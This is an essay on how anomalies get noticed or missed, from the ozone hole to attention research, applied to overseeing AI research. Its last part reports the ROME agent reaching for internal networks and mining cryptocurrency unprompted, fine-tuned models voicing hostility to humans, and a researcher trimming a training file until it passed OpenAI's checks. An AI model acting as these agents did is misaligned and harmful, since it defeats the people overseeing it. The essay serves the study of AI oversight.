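Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* teaches students the popular version of the ozone hole story, in which NASA scientists told their computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found the low ones only when they went back to look after the British discovery. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) admits in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* that he repeated much the same story before he checked it.

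Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey made the British discovery. Their station at Halley had measured ozone from the ground since the 1950s. Its October readings of the total ozone overhead had been falling for years, and in 1983 they dropped below 200 Dobson units for the first time, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 2 mm thick. The decline continued after the station changed instruments. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Schmidt's article, Farman said that winds and temperatures over the station hadn't shifted, so a change in air movement was an unlikely cause. The group published in May 1985 and blamed chlorine from CFCs, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators.

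NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite began measuring ozone over Antarctica in 1978. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who helped process its data, explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software calculated each ozone value using 21 standard profiles. These ran from 200 to 650 units, and the software couldn't calculate values reliably far outside that range. It flagged values under 180 as possibly wrong but never deleted them, according to a letter from McPeters that Pukelsheim (1990) printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*.

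Processing ran about nine months late, so the team didn't reach the October 1983 data until the middle of 1984. The number of flags jumped. The team first suspected the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled that out. They then compared their data with readings from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's readings were wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. The satellite team doubted their own data until October 1984, when new readings from the station agreed with the satellite. In December they submitted an abstract for a conference the following August, and Farman's paper came out in between.

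Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, and Farman remembered things differently. In the interview he claimed that the software was flagging about 70 percent of the October data and that nobody was looking. The abstract, which predates Farman's paper by about five months, is better evidence than anyone's memory, and it shows that somebody at NASA had looked. The only evidence that the team found the problem within hours is its own account. In his letter, McPeters traces the popular version to a colleague who hadn't worked on the data at the time and answered a television interviewer's question incorrectly.

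NASA's team tested whether an instrument fault, the familiar cause, explained the anomaly, instead of assuming that it did. Such a test is only as good as the reference it uses, and this one misled them because the reference had an error that happened to look exactly like normal ozone.

Researchers missed other chances too. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm Halley's low values. His letter went to a centre that flew balloons and rockets, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone there contacted the satellite team. In 1984 Shigeru Chubachi reported low ozone over Japan's Syowa station, but the report had little effect. Satellites had also recorded occasional very low values over Antarctica since 1970, and nobody could tell whether they were errors, so according to Bhartia and McPeters a single reading near 200 was no great surprise. Farman's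 group could see the more surprising year-to-year decline because it had a long record from one place. Schmidt concludes that poor communication between groups contributed more to the delay than too much trust in algorithms.

### What the discoverers had in common

The discoverers knew what normal looked like, and they worked close to the raw data. Bell Burnell could recognise scruff because she had read so much chart without it. They also had time for side issues. Penzias and Wilson spent a year on a hiss that was interfering with their measurements, and Bell Burnell followed up the scruff when she was supposed to be looking for quasars. They could also find someone with the theory or skill they lacked. Fleming, however, had no chemist who could purify penicillin, which delayed work on his discovery.

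However, some of the people who missed out had most of these advantages too. Ohm knew the Holmdel antenna well and kept careful accounts of its noise, and Schisler watched his own radar screen. These advantages may be necessary, but they don't cleanly separate the two groups. The differences were more mundane: Ohm's measurement was too imprecise, Schisler wasn't allowed to publish, and McKellar's readers were in the wrong field.

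In The Scientist's *Can Science Still Afford Serendipity*, the psychologist Wendy Ross says there isn't enough evidence that openness makes people follow up on a chance observation, though historians and psychologists often list open-mindedness as a factor. Time, space and resources do seem to matter.

### Merton's three conditions and Yaqub's four types

The sociologist Robert Merton tried to describe what such findings share. *Serendipity and its study* (Foster and Ellis, 2014) reports that in 1948 he wrote of an "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" that leads to a new theory or extends an old one. A datum is unanticipated if it turns up as a by-product of research on some other hypothesis, anomalous if it conflicts with theory or established facts, and strategic if it has implications for a more general theory.

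The last condition depends on what the observer knows. The hiss at Holmdel had implications for cosmology all along, but Penzias had no way to see them until he spoke to Burke. So an investigator can do everything right and still set a strategic anomaly aside as a nuisance.

Yaqub spent six months in Merton's archive and collected 118 examples of serendipity. He sorted them by whether the researchers had a particular problem in mind and by what the finding solved.

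| Type | Search | What the finding solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | Targeted | The problem under study, by an unexpected route | Goodyear lets rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove and gets heat-resistant rubber |
| Walpolian | Targeted | A different problem | Investigators of a mustard gas accident find a lead for treating cancer |
| Bushian | Untargeted | A problem that already existed | Fahlberg notices a sweet taste on his hands and finds saccharin |
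| Stephanian | Untargeted | A problem that came up later | Benedictus drops a flask that doesn't shatter, and later makes safety glass |

Yaqub also describes four mechanisms of accidental discovery. A theory may make an event stand out, an observer may have unusual habits or instruments, an error may produce the event, or a network may bring it to someone who can use it. He thinks each is necessary to some degree and that none is likely to be sufficient.

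Real cases are hard to classify. Foster and Ellis cite Pek van Andel, who calls penicillin "pseudo-serendipity" because Fleming found something he was looking for in a surprising way. Fleming did want substances that kill bacteria, but he had prepared that plate for a different study, so it still counts as an accidental discovery in the sense used here. Some of Yaqub's examples may be legends. Merton doubted many of the anecdotes he collected, and Yaqub required only that they be plausible. Plausible anecdotes are enough for sorting discoveries into kinds, but they can't show how common each kind is.

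### Unexpected results in ordinary laboratories

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories, where he recorded weekly meetings and interviewed the researchers before and after. He chose projects that were just starting, so nobody knew which would lead to a discovery.

In *How scientists think*, Dunbar reports on four meetings in one of these laboratories. The researchers presented 22 expected findings, 18 unexpected ones, and 30 from exploratory experiments in which they had made no prediction. The group had 176 exchanges about the unexpected findings and 23 about the expected ones, or about ten per unexpected finding and one per expected finding. Twelve of the 18 unexpected findings led to new hypotheses. But the scientists did ignore some surprises, typically ones that came early in a project and contradicted only a minor assumption made to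 get the experiment to work. They paid attention to surprises that contradicted a core assumption of the field or came late in the project.

*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004), which Dunbar co-authored, reports larger counts from 12 meetings in three laboratories. The meetings covered 165 experiments and 417 results. More than half of the results, 223, contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists first blamed the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of these and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27.

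The scientists then followed up 154 of the 223 odd results, and 84 recurred. They gave theoretical explanations for 51 of these and methodological ones for the other 33. The share of theoretical explanations rose from 12 percent to 61 percent because the scientists had seen the results again.

The scientists blamed the method first, but they mostly went on to test that explanation rather than using it to dismiss the anomaly. In interviews they said that method errors are very common, and their own results support this, since 70 of the 154 follow-ups failed to reproduce the anomaly. The worrying results are the 69 that nobody followed up.

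Fugelsang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 32 students to judge whether a red pill made patients happy. The students gave less weight to strong evidence for an effect if they had read that the pill was a kind of drug with no known link to mood than if they had read about a plausible mechanism. After 40 patients the difference was no longer significant.

### The anomalies that left no record

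The four famous cases have the same weakness as Kuhn's. Historians know about them because someone succeeded. In *On Serendipity in Science*, Copeland argues that people recognise serendipity only after it has produced something valuable. *Operationalizing Serendipity* (Yao, Samantray and colleagues, 2025) opens with a typical list of six celebrated accidents, including penicillin and the microwave background, and credits each to an investigator who was prepared to see its significance. Such a list can't show whether prepared investigators usually notice anomalies, because it leaves out the prepared investigators who missed them.

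Counting accidents among successful papers doesn't help much either. Foster and Ellis describe Juan Miguel Campanario's study of 205 highly cited papers, in which 17 authors, or 8.3 percent, mentioned some kind of serendipity. The true share may well be higher, since scientists tend to tidy up their accounts. But even a perfect count of the successes that began by accident would leave out the accidents that led nowhere.

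The near misses partly correct this problem. They show that competent people overlook or set aside real anomalies, sometimes for decades, and they let us compare people who had similar evidence. But historians know about Ohm and McKellar only because Penzias and Wilson succeeded later. If everyone had missed the microwave background, nobody would have looked back for near misses.

Five investigators or teams mentioned here measured something like the microwave background, and one of them recognised it as a real anomaly. Suppose, as a rough model, that each observer of any anomaly has an independent one-in-five chance of recognising it. An anomaly that five observers come across then goes unrecognised with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, compared with 80 percent for an anomaly that only one observer comes across. The historical record will therefore over-represent anomalies that lasted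 long enough for several people to see them, as all four cases here did. Schmidt thinks that another group would have reported the ozone hole soon enough if Farman hadn't, but no other group can report an anomaly that appears only once, in one laboratory.

Dunbar's method is a better correction, because it starts with all the results that came up at a meeting, whatever became of them. It also allows a guess at how many repeatable anomalies the laboratories missed. If the 69 anomalies that nobody followed up would have recurred as often as the others, about 38 of them were repeatable, nearly a third of all the repeatable ones. This estimate is probably too high, since the scientists presumably pursued the more promising results. Some repeatable anomalies also come from a persistent fault in the experimental method rather than a new phenomenon. But these were leading laboratories, so the figure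 could easily be higher elsewhere.

Dunbar's team could count a result as unexpected only if it contradicted a stated prediction or surprised the scientist. The 417 therefore leave out any anomaly, such as a strange band on a gel, that the researcher never noticed or never thought worth showing to the group. Watching more meetings would not reveal these misses, so measuring them requires an experiment in which someone else has planted the anomaly.

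## How a task narrows what people see

Psychologists have planted anomalies in front of people since the 1970s, mainly to study attention. They give someone a task, put something unexpected in plain view, and afterwards ask what the person saw. Many people report nothing unusual. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when someone fails to notice a visible thing while attending to something else.

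An overseer of AI research could miss an anomaly by looking at a chart or transcript without noticing what is there. They could also choose an analysis that never shows the anomaly, or lose concentration during a long stretch of monitoring in which almost everything is normal. Psychologists have studied these three failures with different experiments, and a result about one is only weak evidence about the others.

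### Looking without seeing

Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, showed 192 people a 75-second video of a team in white and a team in black passing basketballs. Each viewer counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, either a woman with an umbrella or someone in a gorilla suit walked through the players for five seconds. Overall, 46 percent of viewers didn't notice the woman or the gorilla. When viewers had to keep separate counts of bounced and thrown passes, the share who noticed fell from 64 to 45 percent. The gorilla was black, and 58 percent of those following the black team saw it, compared with 27 percent of those following the white team.

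Experts miss things as well. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, asked 24 radiologists to search five lung CT scans for nodules, small spots that can be an early sign of cancer. Each scan was a stack of images they scrolled through. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan, where it faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report it, although an eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. When the researchers showed them the image afterwards, all 24 could see the gorilla. Training may have helped a little, since none of the novices in the experiment noticed it, according to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*.

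In the eye-tracking result, those 12 radiologists completed one of the five steps of noticing (looking at the record) but not another (seeing the event as odd). A log showing that an overseer opened a transcript is therefore poor evidence that the overseer would have noticed something strange in it.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found experiments in which people missed abnormalities that, unlike the gorilla, mattered clinically. In one of them, *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams and colleagues, 2021), 50 radiologists searched for lung nodules in a scan that also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. 66 percent missed the mass and 30 percent missed the lymph nodes. When another 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3 percent missed the mass and 10 percent missed the lymph nodes.

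Charts can produce the same failure. In *Jurassic Mark*, Boger, Most and Franconeri showed people quick series of scatterplots and asked them to judge the position of the blue crosses. In two of the plots, the green circles formed a dinosaur. With one second per plot, 14 of 15 people missed it, and with two and a half seconds, 11 of 18 did. Among people told only to watch for anything unusual, 5 of 20 missed it at the faster speed and 2 of 19 at the slower. Some of the sightings are doubtful, because the same people also reported seeing a gorilla or other things that weren't there. The gap is still large if the doubtful reports at the slower speed count as misses, with 12 of 19 people seeing the dinosaur without a task and 5 of 18 seeing it with one.

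Warning people that something odd might happen seems to help them much less than freeing them from the task. The University of Illinois News Bureau reports a later experiment in which Simons showed people a new gorilla video with two further surprises. Among people who already knew about the original video, 17 percent noticed at least one of the surprises, compared with 29 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Those familiar with the original knew that something odd might happen, but they still had passes to count. An overseer who has promised to watch for anything strange but must also approve a training run by noon is in a similar position.

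"Blindness" may be too strong a word. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) describes newer evidence that people have some awareness of objects they don't knowingly see. That matters for theories of perception, but an overseer can't report an impression they don't know they have. Most of the experiments involve only a few seconds of viewing, so they apply more to glancing at a dashboard than to careful reading. But extra time doesn't always prevent the problem, since the radiologists who missed the gorilla could scroll back and forth.

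### The gorilla in the data set

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested whether something similar happens when people analyse data. They invented the body mass index (BMI) and one day's step count for 1,786 people, in separate files for men and women. Plotting steps against BMI produced a picture of a waving gorilla.

One group of students had three hypotheses to consider: that men and women differ in their average number of steps, that steps and BMI are negatively correlated in women, and that they are positively correlated in men. These students also had to say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data set.

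Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* reports that 5 of the 19 students with hypotheses found the gorilla (26 percent), compared with 9 of the 14 without (64 percent). Yanai and Lercher describe the students without hypotheses as almost five times more likely to find it, but their figure is an odds ratio of 4.8. The probability of finding it was about 2.4 times as high in that group.

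Yanai and Lercher conclude that the hypotheses were a liability, at least in this setting. Students could compare two averages and calculate two correlations without plotting the data, and those given these tasks very often didn't plot it. Yanai and Lercher still want scientists to use hypotheses, but recommend alternating between testing ideas and exploring the data, since exploration also produces many false leads that only testing can expose.

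The evidence is fairly thin. The reported p-value is 0.034, and if one more of the 19 students had found the gorilla, the same test would have given about 0.065. A reanalysis by Bayesian Spectacles found the data about six times more likely if hypotheses make people miss the gorilla than if they make no difference. Someone who started out undecided should end up about 86 percent confident that the effect is real. The reanalysts think the idea is plausible and would like a larger experiment.

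Another possible explanation is that some students with hypotheses ran out of time or patience, because they had more work to do before they reached the open question. Consistent with this, Yanai and Lercher found that students with hypotheses had about twice the odds of not starting or of giving up early, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Whatever the explanation, most of the students who missed the gorilla presumably never had it on their screens, so the failure was in their analysis and looking harder would not have helped. An overseer would make the same mistake by confirming that a score rose and never plotting the individual results behind it. The same risk may apply to AI systems, and researchers have since given the gorilla data to language models.

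### Whether anyone can explore without a hypothesis

In *The data-hypothesis relationship* (2021), Felin, Koenderink and colleagues object that a gorilla in health data is about as useful to a scientist as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist. Everyone recognises a gorilla, but scientists have to work out what a new finding means. They also compare the experiment to a magic trick in which the magician hides an object, distracts the audience and then reveals what they missed.

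In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) reply that the distraction was no flaw, because they wanted to test whether hypotheses distract people. They used the gorilla only to check whether students had plotted the data. This is a good answer, but it means the experiment measured only whether students took a standard first step in analysis. It can't show whether they would have recognised a real discovery after plotting the data.

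A more serious objection is that nobody can explore data without a hypothesis of some kind. Felin and colleagues compare exploration to fishing, where the choice of net depends on what the fisher expects to catch. Without some idea of what matters, an analyst has no reason to plot one thing rather than another. Yanai and Lercher accept that explorers need background knowledge, but think their critics use the word "hypothesis" so broadly that it covers every thought a scientist has. They reserve it for an idea that someone sets out to test.

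Both sides cite the same discovery. In 1979 physiologists found an electric current in the heart's natural pacemaker that behaved so oddly that they called it "funny". Yanai and Lercher use it as an example of data that raised a question no one had set out to ask. But one of the critics, Denis Noble, was involved in the research. *Data bias* (Felin, Koenderink and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, answers that the current fitted an existing model almost exactly, except that it failed to reverse direction when the voltage across the cell membrane became more negative. Many other currents don't reverse either, so this one was odd only because the model predicted that it would.

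The heart current supports Kuhn's claim that precise expectations expose anomalies, and it is consistent with the gorilla experiment. Both groups of students presumably had similar background knowledge, including some idea of what a plot of steps against BMI should look like, but they had different assignments. Knowing what is normal can help someone notice an anomaly, but an assignment to test three particular claims takes up effort they might otherwise spend looking for one.

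The critics' point gets stronger as data sets grow. Two numerical variables can be plotted against each other in one obvious way, but 100 variables make 4,950 pairs, even before anyone divides the data into subgroups. Telling someone to explore helps little unless they have some idea where to start. Having no set question should therefore help an overseer most when the data set is small or when they already know it well.

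### Rare targets

People also miss more of what they are deliberately looking for when it is rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people search images for a known target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the miss rate in that study rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. The searchers knew what the target was, so the effect is relevant to an overseer checking for a familiar warning sign. Someone looking for a kind of behaviour that nobody has described yet would probably do worse.

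The effect also appears in hospitals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half were positive, and missed 12 percent. They presumably knew that no patient depended on these readings, so prevalence may not account for the whole difference.

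People miss very rare targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a mobile game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection seems to depend on how often the particular item appears, even if illegal items as a group are fairly common. An overseer who regularly catches agents cheating on tests may still be poor at catching a rarer problem.

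One explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare. Suppose a reader scores each case by how suspicious it looks, and the scores average 0 for ordinary cases and 3 for real targets, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A reader who flags everything above 1.5 misses 7 percent of targets and wrongly flags 7 percent of ordinary cases. Raising the threshold to 2.5 increases the miss rate to 31 percent and lowers the false alarm rate to 0.6 percent. In 10,000 cases with 100 targets, the higher threshold adds about 24 misses and prevents about 600 false alarms. The higher threshold is therefore better unless a miss is more than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm, which may well be true in cancer screening or AI safety.

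Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from ordinary cases didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported the largest shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. An overseer who investigates one flag after another and finds nothing wrong gets similar feedback.

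*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different cause. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls, with the T present in either 10 or 50 percent of them. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers took this into account, rarity explained little of the remaining difference in most analyses. The researchers still think rarity has some direct effect.

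The two explanations don't fully agree. People were less accurate when their minds wandered, whether or not a T was present, which looks more like a loss of ability than a higher threshold, but Caruso and colleagues found no consistent loss of ability. The researchers also didn't control whose mind wandered, so a third factor such as tiredness could have caused both the wandering and the misses. The difference matters in practice because an instruction to flag more freely could correct an overseer's high threshold but wouldn't stop their mind from wandering.

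### Watching a machine that is usually right

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers who automate a factory or an aircraft because people are unreliable still leave a person to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. She cited research on vigilance which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. The person also gets little practice at running the system, although a failure may demand more skill than ordinary operation did.

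Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. People caught about 33 percent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 percent when its reliability kept changing. They did much better when monitoring the engines was their only job. Long periods of monitoring and competing tasks therefore worsen each other's effects, and an overseer of AI research is likely to face both.

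Experts also rely too much on automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They were judging a definite case with the image in front of them rather than keeping a long watch, much like an overseer who reads an agent's summary next to the data.

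There is newer evidence for the loss of skill too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for detecting polyps. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so other changes at the centres might explain part of the drop.

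Bainbridge also saw a problem that practice and concentration can't solve. If a computer makes decisions faster than its operator can, or uses more information, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Someone overseeing a team of agents that scores dozens of methods a day is in roughly that position, and would have no reason to investigate an anomaly that left the scores looking normal.

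## How surprising AI behaviour has come to light

The best evidence on how people notice anomalies in real AI research is the discoverers' own accounts. These anomalies aren't planted, so researchers can't check what people missed the way psychologists can in an experiment.

### A training run that nobody stopped

Researchers who train a neural network usually hold back some data for testing. If the network answers its training examples perfectly but does no better than chance on the held-back ones, it has memorised the answers without learning the rule. Researchers normally stop training at that point, because continuing seldom helps.

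For *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks at OpenAI to fill the gaps in tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do after 12. In a typical run, the network answered the training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It improved very little on the held-back examples in the first 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to do as well on them. The team called this late jump grokking.

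According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a team member who was training a network went on holiday and forgot to stop the training. Automatic tests then showed the rest of the team that the network had become accurate on sums it had never seen. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left experiments running for days instead of hours and found the result when they came back. The accounts differ on who saw it first, but in both, the training ran long by mistake. The team had taken the flat test score as a sign of ordinary memorisation, and they accepted the jump in accuracy as real after they saw it with other tasks and networks.

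The habit of stopping early had prevented the anomaly, so there was nothing to record. Priestley's standard test for air had similarly hidden oxygen until he tried other proportions.

Even a long run might have shown nothing odd with a slightly different set-up. For one task, when the training data covered 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the wait for the test score to rise by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. With much more data, the training and test scores rose together. On one harder operation, the network never learned the rule in the time allowed, even with 95 percent of the table. An overseer looking at a flat test score can't tell whether it will rise later or stay flat.

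Later work made it very unlikely that grokking was caused by a bug. Neel Nanda took apart a small network that had grokked and found that the sudden jump in its score came from a general solution it had built up gradually while still relying on memorised answers. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in much simpler methods, including linear regression. Most of this research uses very small models, so it is weak evidence that a large model would suddenly acquire a dangerous skill late in training. It does show that a network can keep changing while its test score stays flat.

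The abstract of the grokking paper describes a study of how networks generalise and doesn't mention the training run that someone forgot to stop, so anyone counting accidental discoveries from abstracts would miss this one.

### A model that rated itself badly

Researchers also discovered emergent misalignment by luck, though this time a person had to ask the right question. In 2024 Jan Betley and his colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, were studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised data set. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes a model that was fine-tuned on risky choices and then called its own approach bold and risk-seeking, although the word "risk" never appeared in the data.

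Betley describes the rest in *Finding Emergent Misalignment*. The team had submitted a paper on this work and decided to strengthen it with more experiments. One option was a failed experiment from their backlog, in which they would train a model to write insecure code and then ask the model whether it did so. The experiment had failed because OpenAI's automatic checks rejected the training file. Betley removed the most suspicious-looking examples, had GPT-4o rate how suspicious the rest were, and searched for the cut-off that kept the most examples while still passing the checks.

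The plan was to ask the trained model about its code, and it rated the code's security at 15 out of 100. But Betley also asked how aligned the model was with human values, and says he doesn't know why. It rated itself 40 out of 100, much lower than the original model's answers.

A low self-rating could mean very little, since a model that describes its code as bad might mark itself down on everything. When Betley told his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, she suggested asking for a napalm recipe to see whether the model really was misaligned. It refused, but this was falsely reassuring because models trained this way typically still refuse openly harmful requests. The two then asked it for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some tries they got a clearly hostile answer.

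Betley lists points at which his team could have missed the misalignment. They could have published without the extra experiments, or given up when OpenAI rejected the file. A stricter check would have left them with fewer examples, and the effect is very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000. The final wording of the question about humans and AIs produces a misaligned answer only about 5 percent of the time. If the early wording was no better, ten tries had about a 40 percent chance of showing the problem. Betley doesn't remember the exact early wording, but he is certain he asked fewer than 100 times.

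Betley points out that a colleague might have asked a similar question later, which could also have led to the discovery. But he suspects that other researchers have come just as close to something interesting and missed it.

### Ruling out simpler causes

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment. As expected, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new coding requests. But it also gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned the same way, it gave them about 50 percent of the time.

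The team tested three simpler explanations. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have the same effect, so training on code in general wasn't the cause. A jailbroken model, fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, complied with those requests but didn't show the same broad hostility, so the loss of safety habits was not the whole explanation. When the model was trained on the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class, the misalignment mostly disappeared. The team concluded that the apparent intent behind the code mattered as well as the code itself.

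The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Quanta Magazine gives a rate of 5.9 percent on a larger set. A reader commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, gives 5.7 percent on questions the team fixed in advance, against 5.2 percent for the jailbroken model. The two models were nearly the same on those questions, so the contrast between them comes largely from the selected ones. Selection can exaggerate how common the hostile answers are, but it wouldn't explain why the original model gave none to the same questions.

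Before publishing, the team also asked people to predict the outcome, without telling them that it was surprising. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that these people did not expect the result, and that he knows of no earlier theoretical argument that predicted it. He calls the survey small, but it is valuable because it was done before publication, after which many people could have persuaded themselves that they had expected the result. If experts didn't expect the behaviour, probably nobody had written a test for it.

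### What researchers have learned since

Insecure code is a fairly weak way to produce emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned and 99 percent were coherent. For the best open model trained on insecure code, 6 percent were misaligned and 67 percent were coherent. They found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27 to 35 percent for the same three kinds of advice, using 168 questions with eight answers each. A commenter objects that bad medical advice is much closer to bad relationship advice than code is to either. That is a fair point about how broad the effect is, but a model that answers a question about boredom with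 a dangerous suggestion is a problem whichever data set caused it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also found the effect after reinforcement learning and in models without safety training. They traced it to internal features that resemble a character type, including a "toxic persona" that fine-tuning strengthens. A small amount of further training on good examples largely reversed the effect.

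There is now some doubt that malicious intent in the training data explains the misalignment. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that misalignment research needs stronger evidence, describes models fine-tuned on harmless data about aesthetic or scatological tastes. Of the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9 percent) were misaligned after training on the aesthetic data and 47 of 1,039 (4.5 percent) after training on the scatological data. These rates are far below those for models fine-tuned on bad advice, so malice in the data may still strengthen the effect without being necessary for it.

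In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before the narrow fine-tuning, and used it to partly predict how aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. If this holds up, researchers looking for such behaviour could choose which questions to ask instead of relying on luck.

### An alarm from the firewall

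Betley's team found the problem while examining its model, but the team that trained ROME, an AI agent from a group affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, was not looking for misbehaviour. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, says the first sign came when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

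The team at first treated the firewall alerts as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the reinforcement learning records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs of those episodes showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the alerts without being instructed to.

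The timestamps alone would have been weaker evidence than they seem. The software that ran ROME's training environments can handle tens of thousands at once, so on a busy server almost any alert would coincide with some agent using a tool. The match became convincing when the team found the commands in the logs.

The training curves had shown no sign of the problem. The reward depended on how well the agent did its tasks, which unauthorised network traffic needn't affect. The firewall was useful because it monitored the traffic itself, for people with a different job. The evidence was already in the training records, but nobody had picked it out until the alarm gave the team a reason to search and a specific time to check.

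The team doesn't say how many alerts there were or how long it took to connect them with the agent, details that would help in judging the case. News of the incident also spread slowly. The paper dates from December, but the account appears in the middle of a long section on training data, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* came out only in March 2026.

### Why recurrence matters

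The ROME team was arguably right to begin with an ordinary explanation and right to abandon it later. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that after the first alert the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of an ordinary fault, so the chance that the agent is responsible is 5 percent. Suppose also that the alert will come back in any later run with probability 0.2 if the cause is a fault and 0.9 if it is the agent. Each recurrence then multiplies the odds in favour of the agent by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. After three recurrences the odds are

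(1/19) × 4.5³ ≈ 4.8,

which is a probability of 4.8/5.8, or about 0.83. After one recurrence the probability is only 0.19, and after two it is 0.52. An overseer who closed the case after the first repeat would still be betting on the likelier cause.

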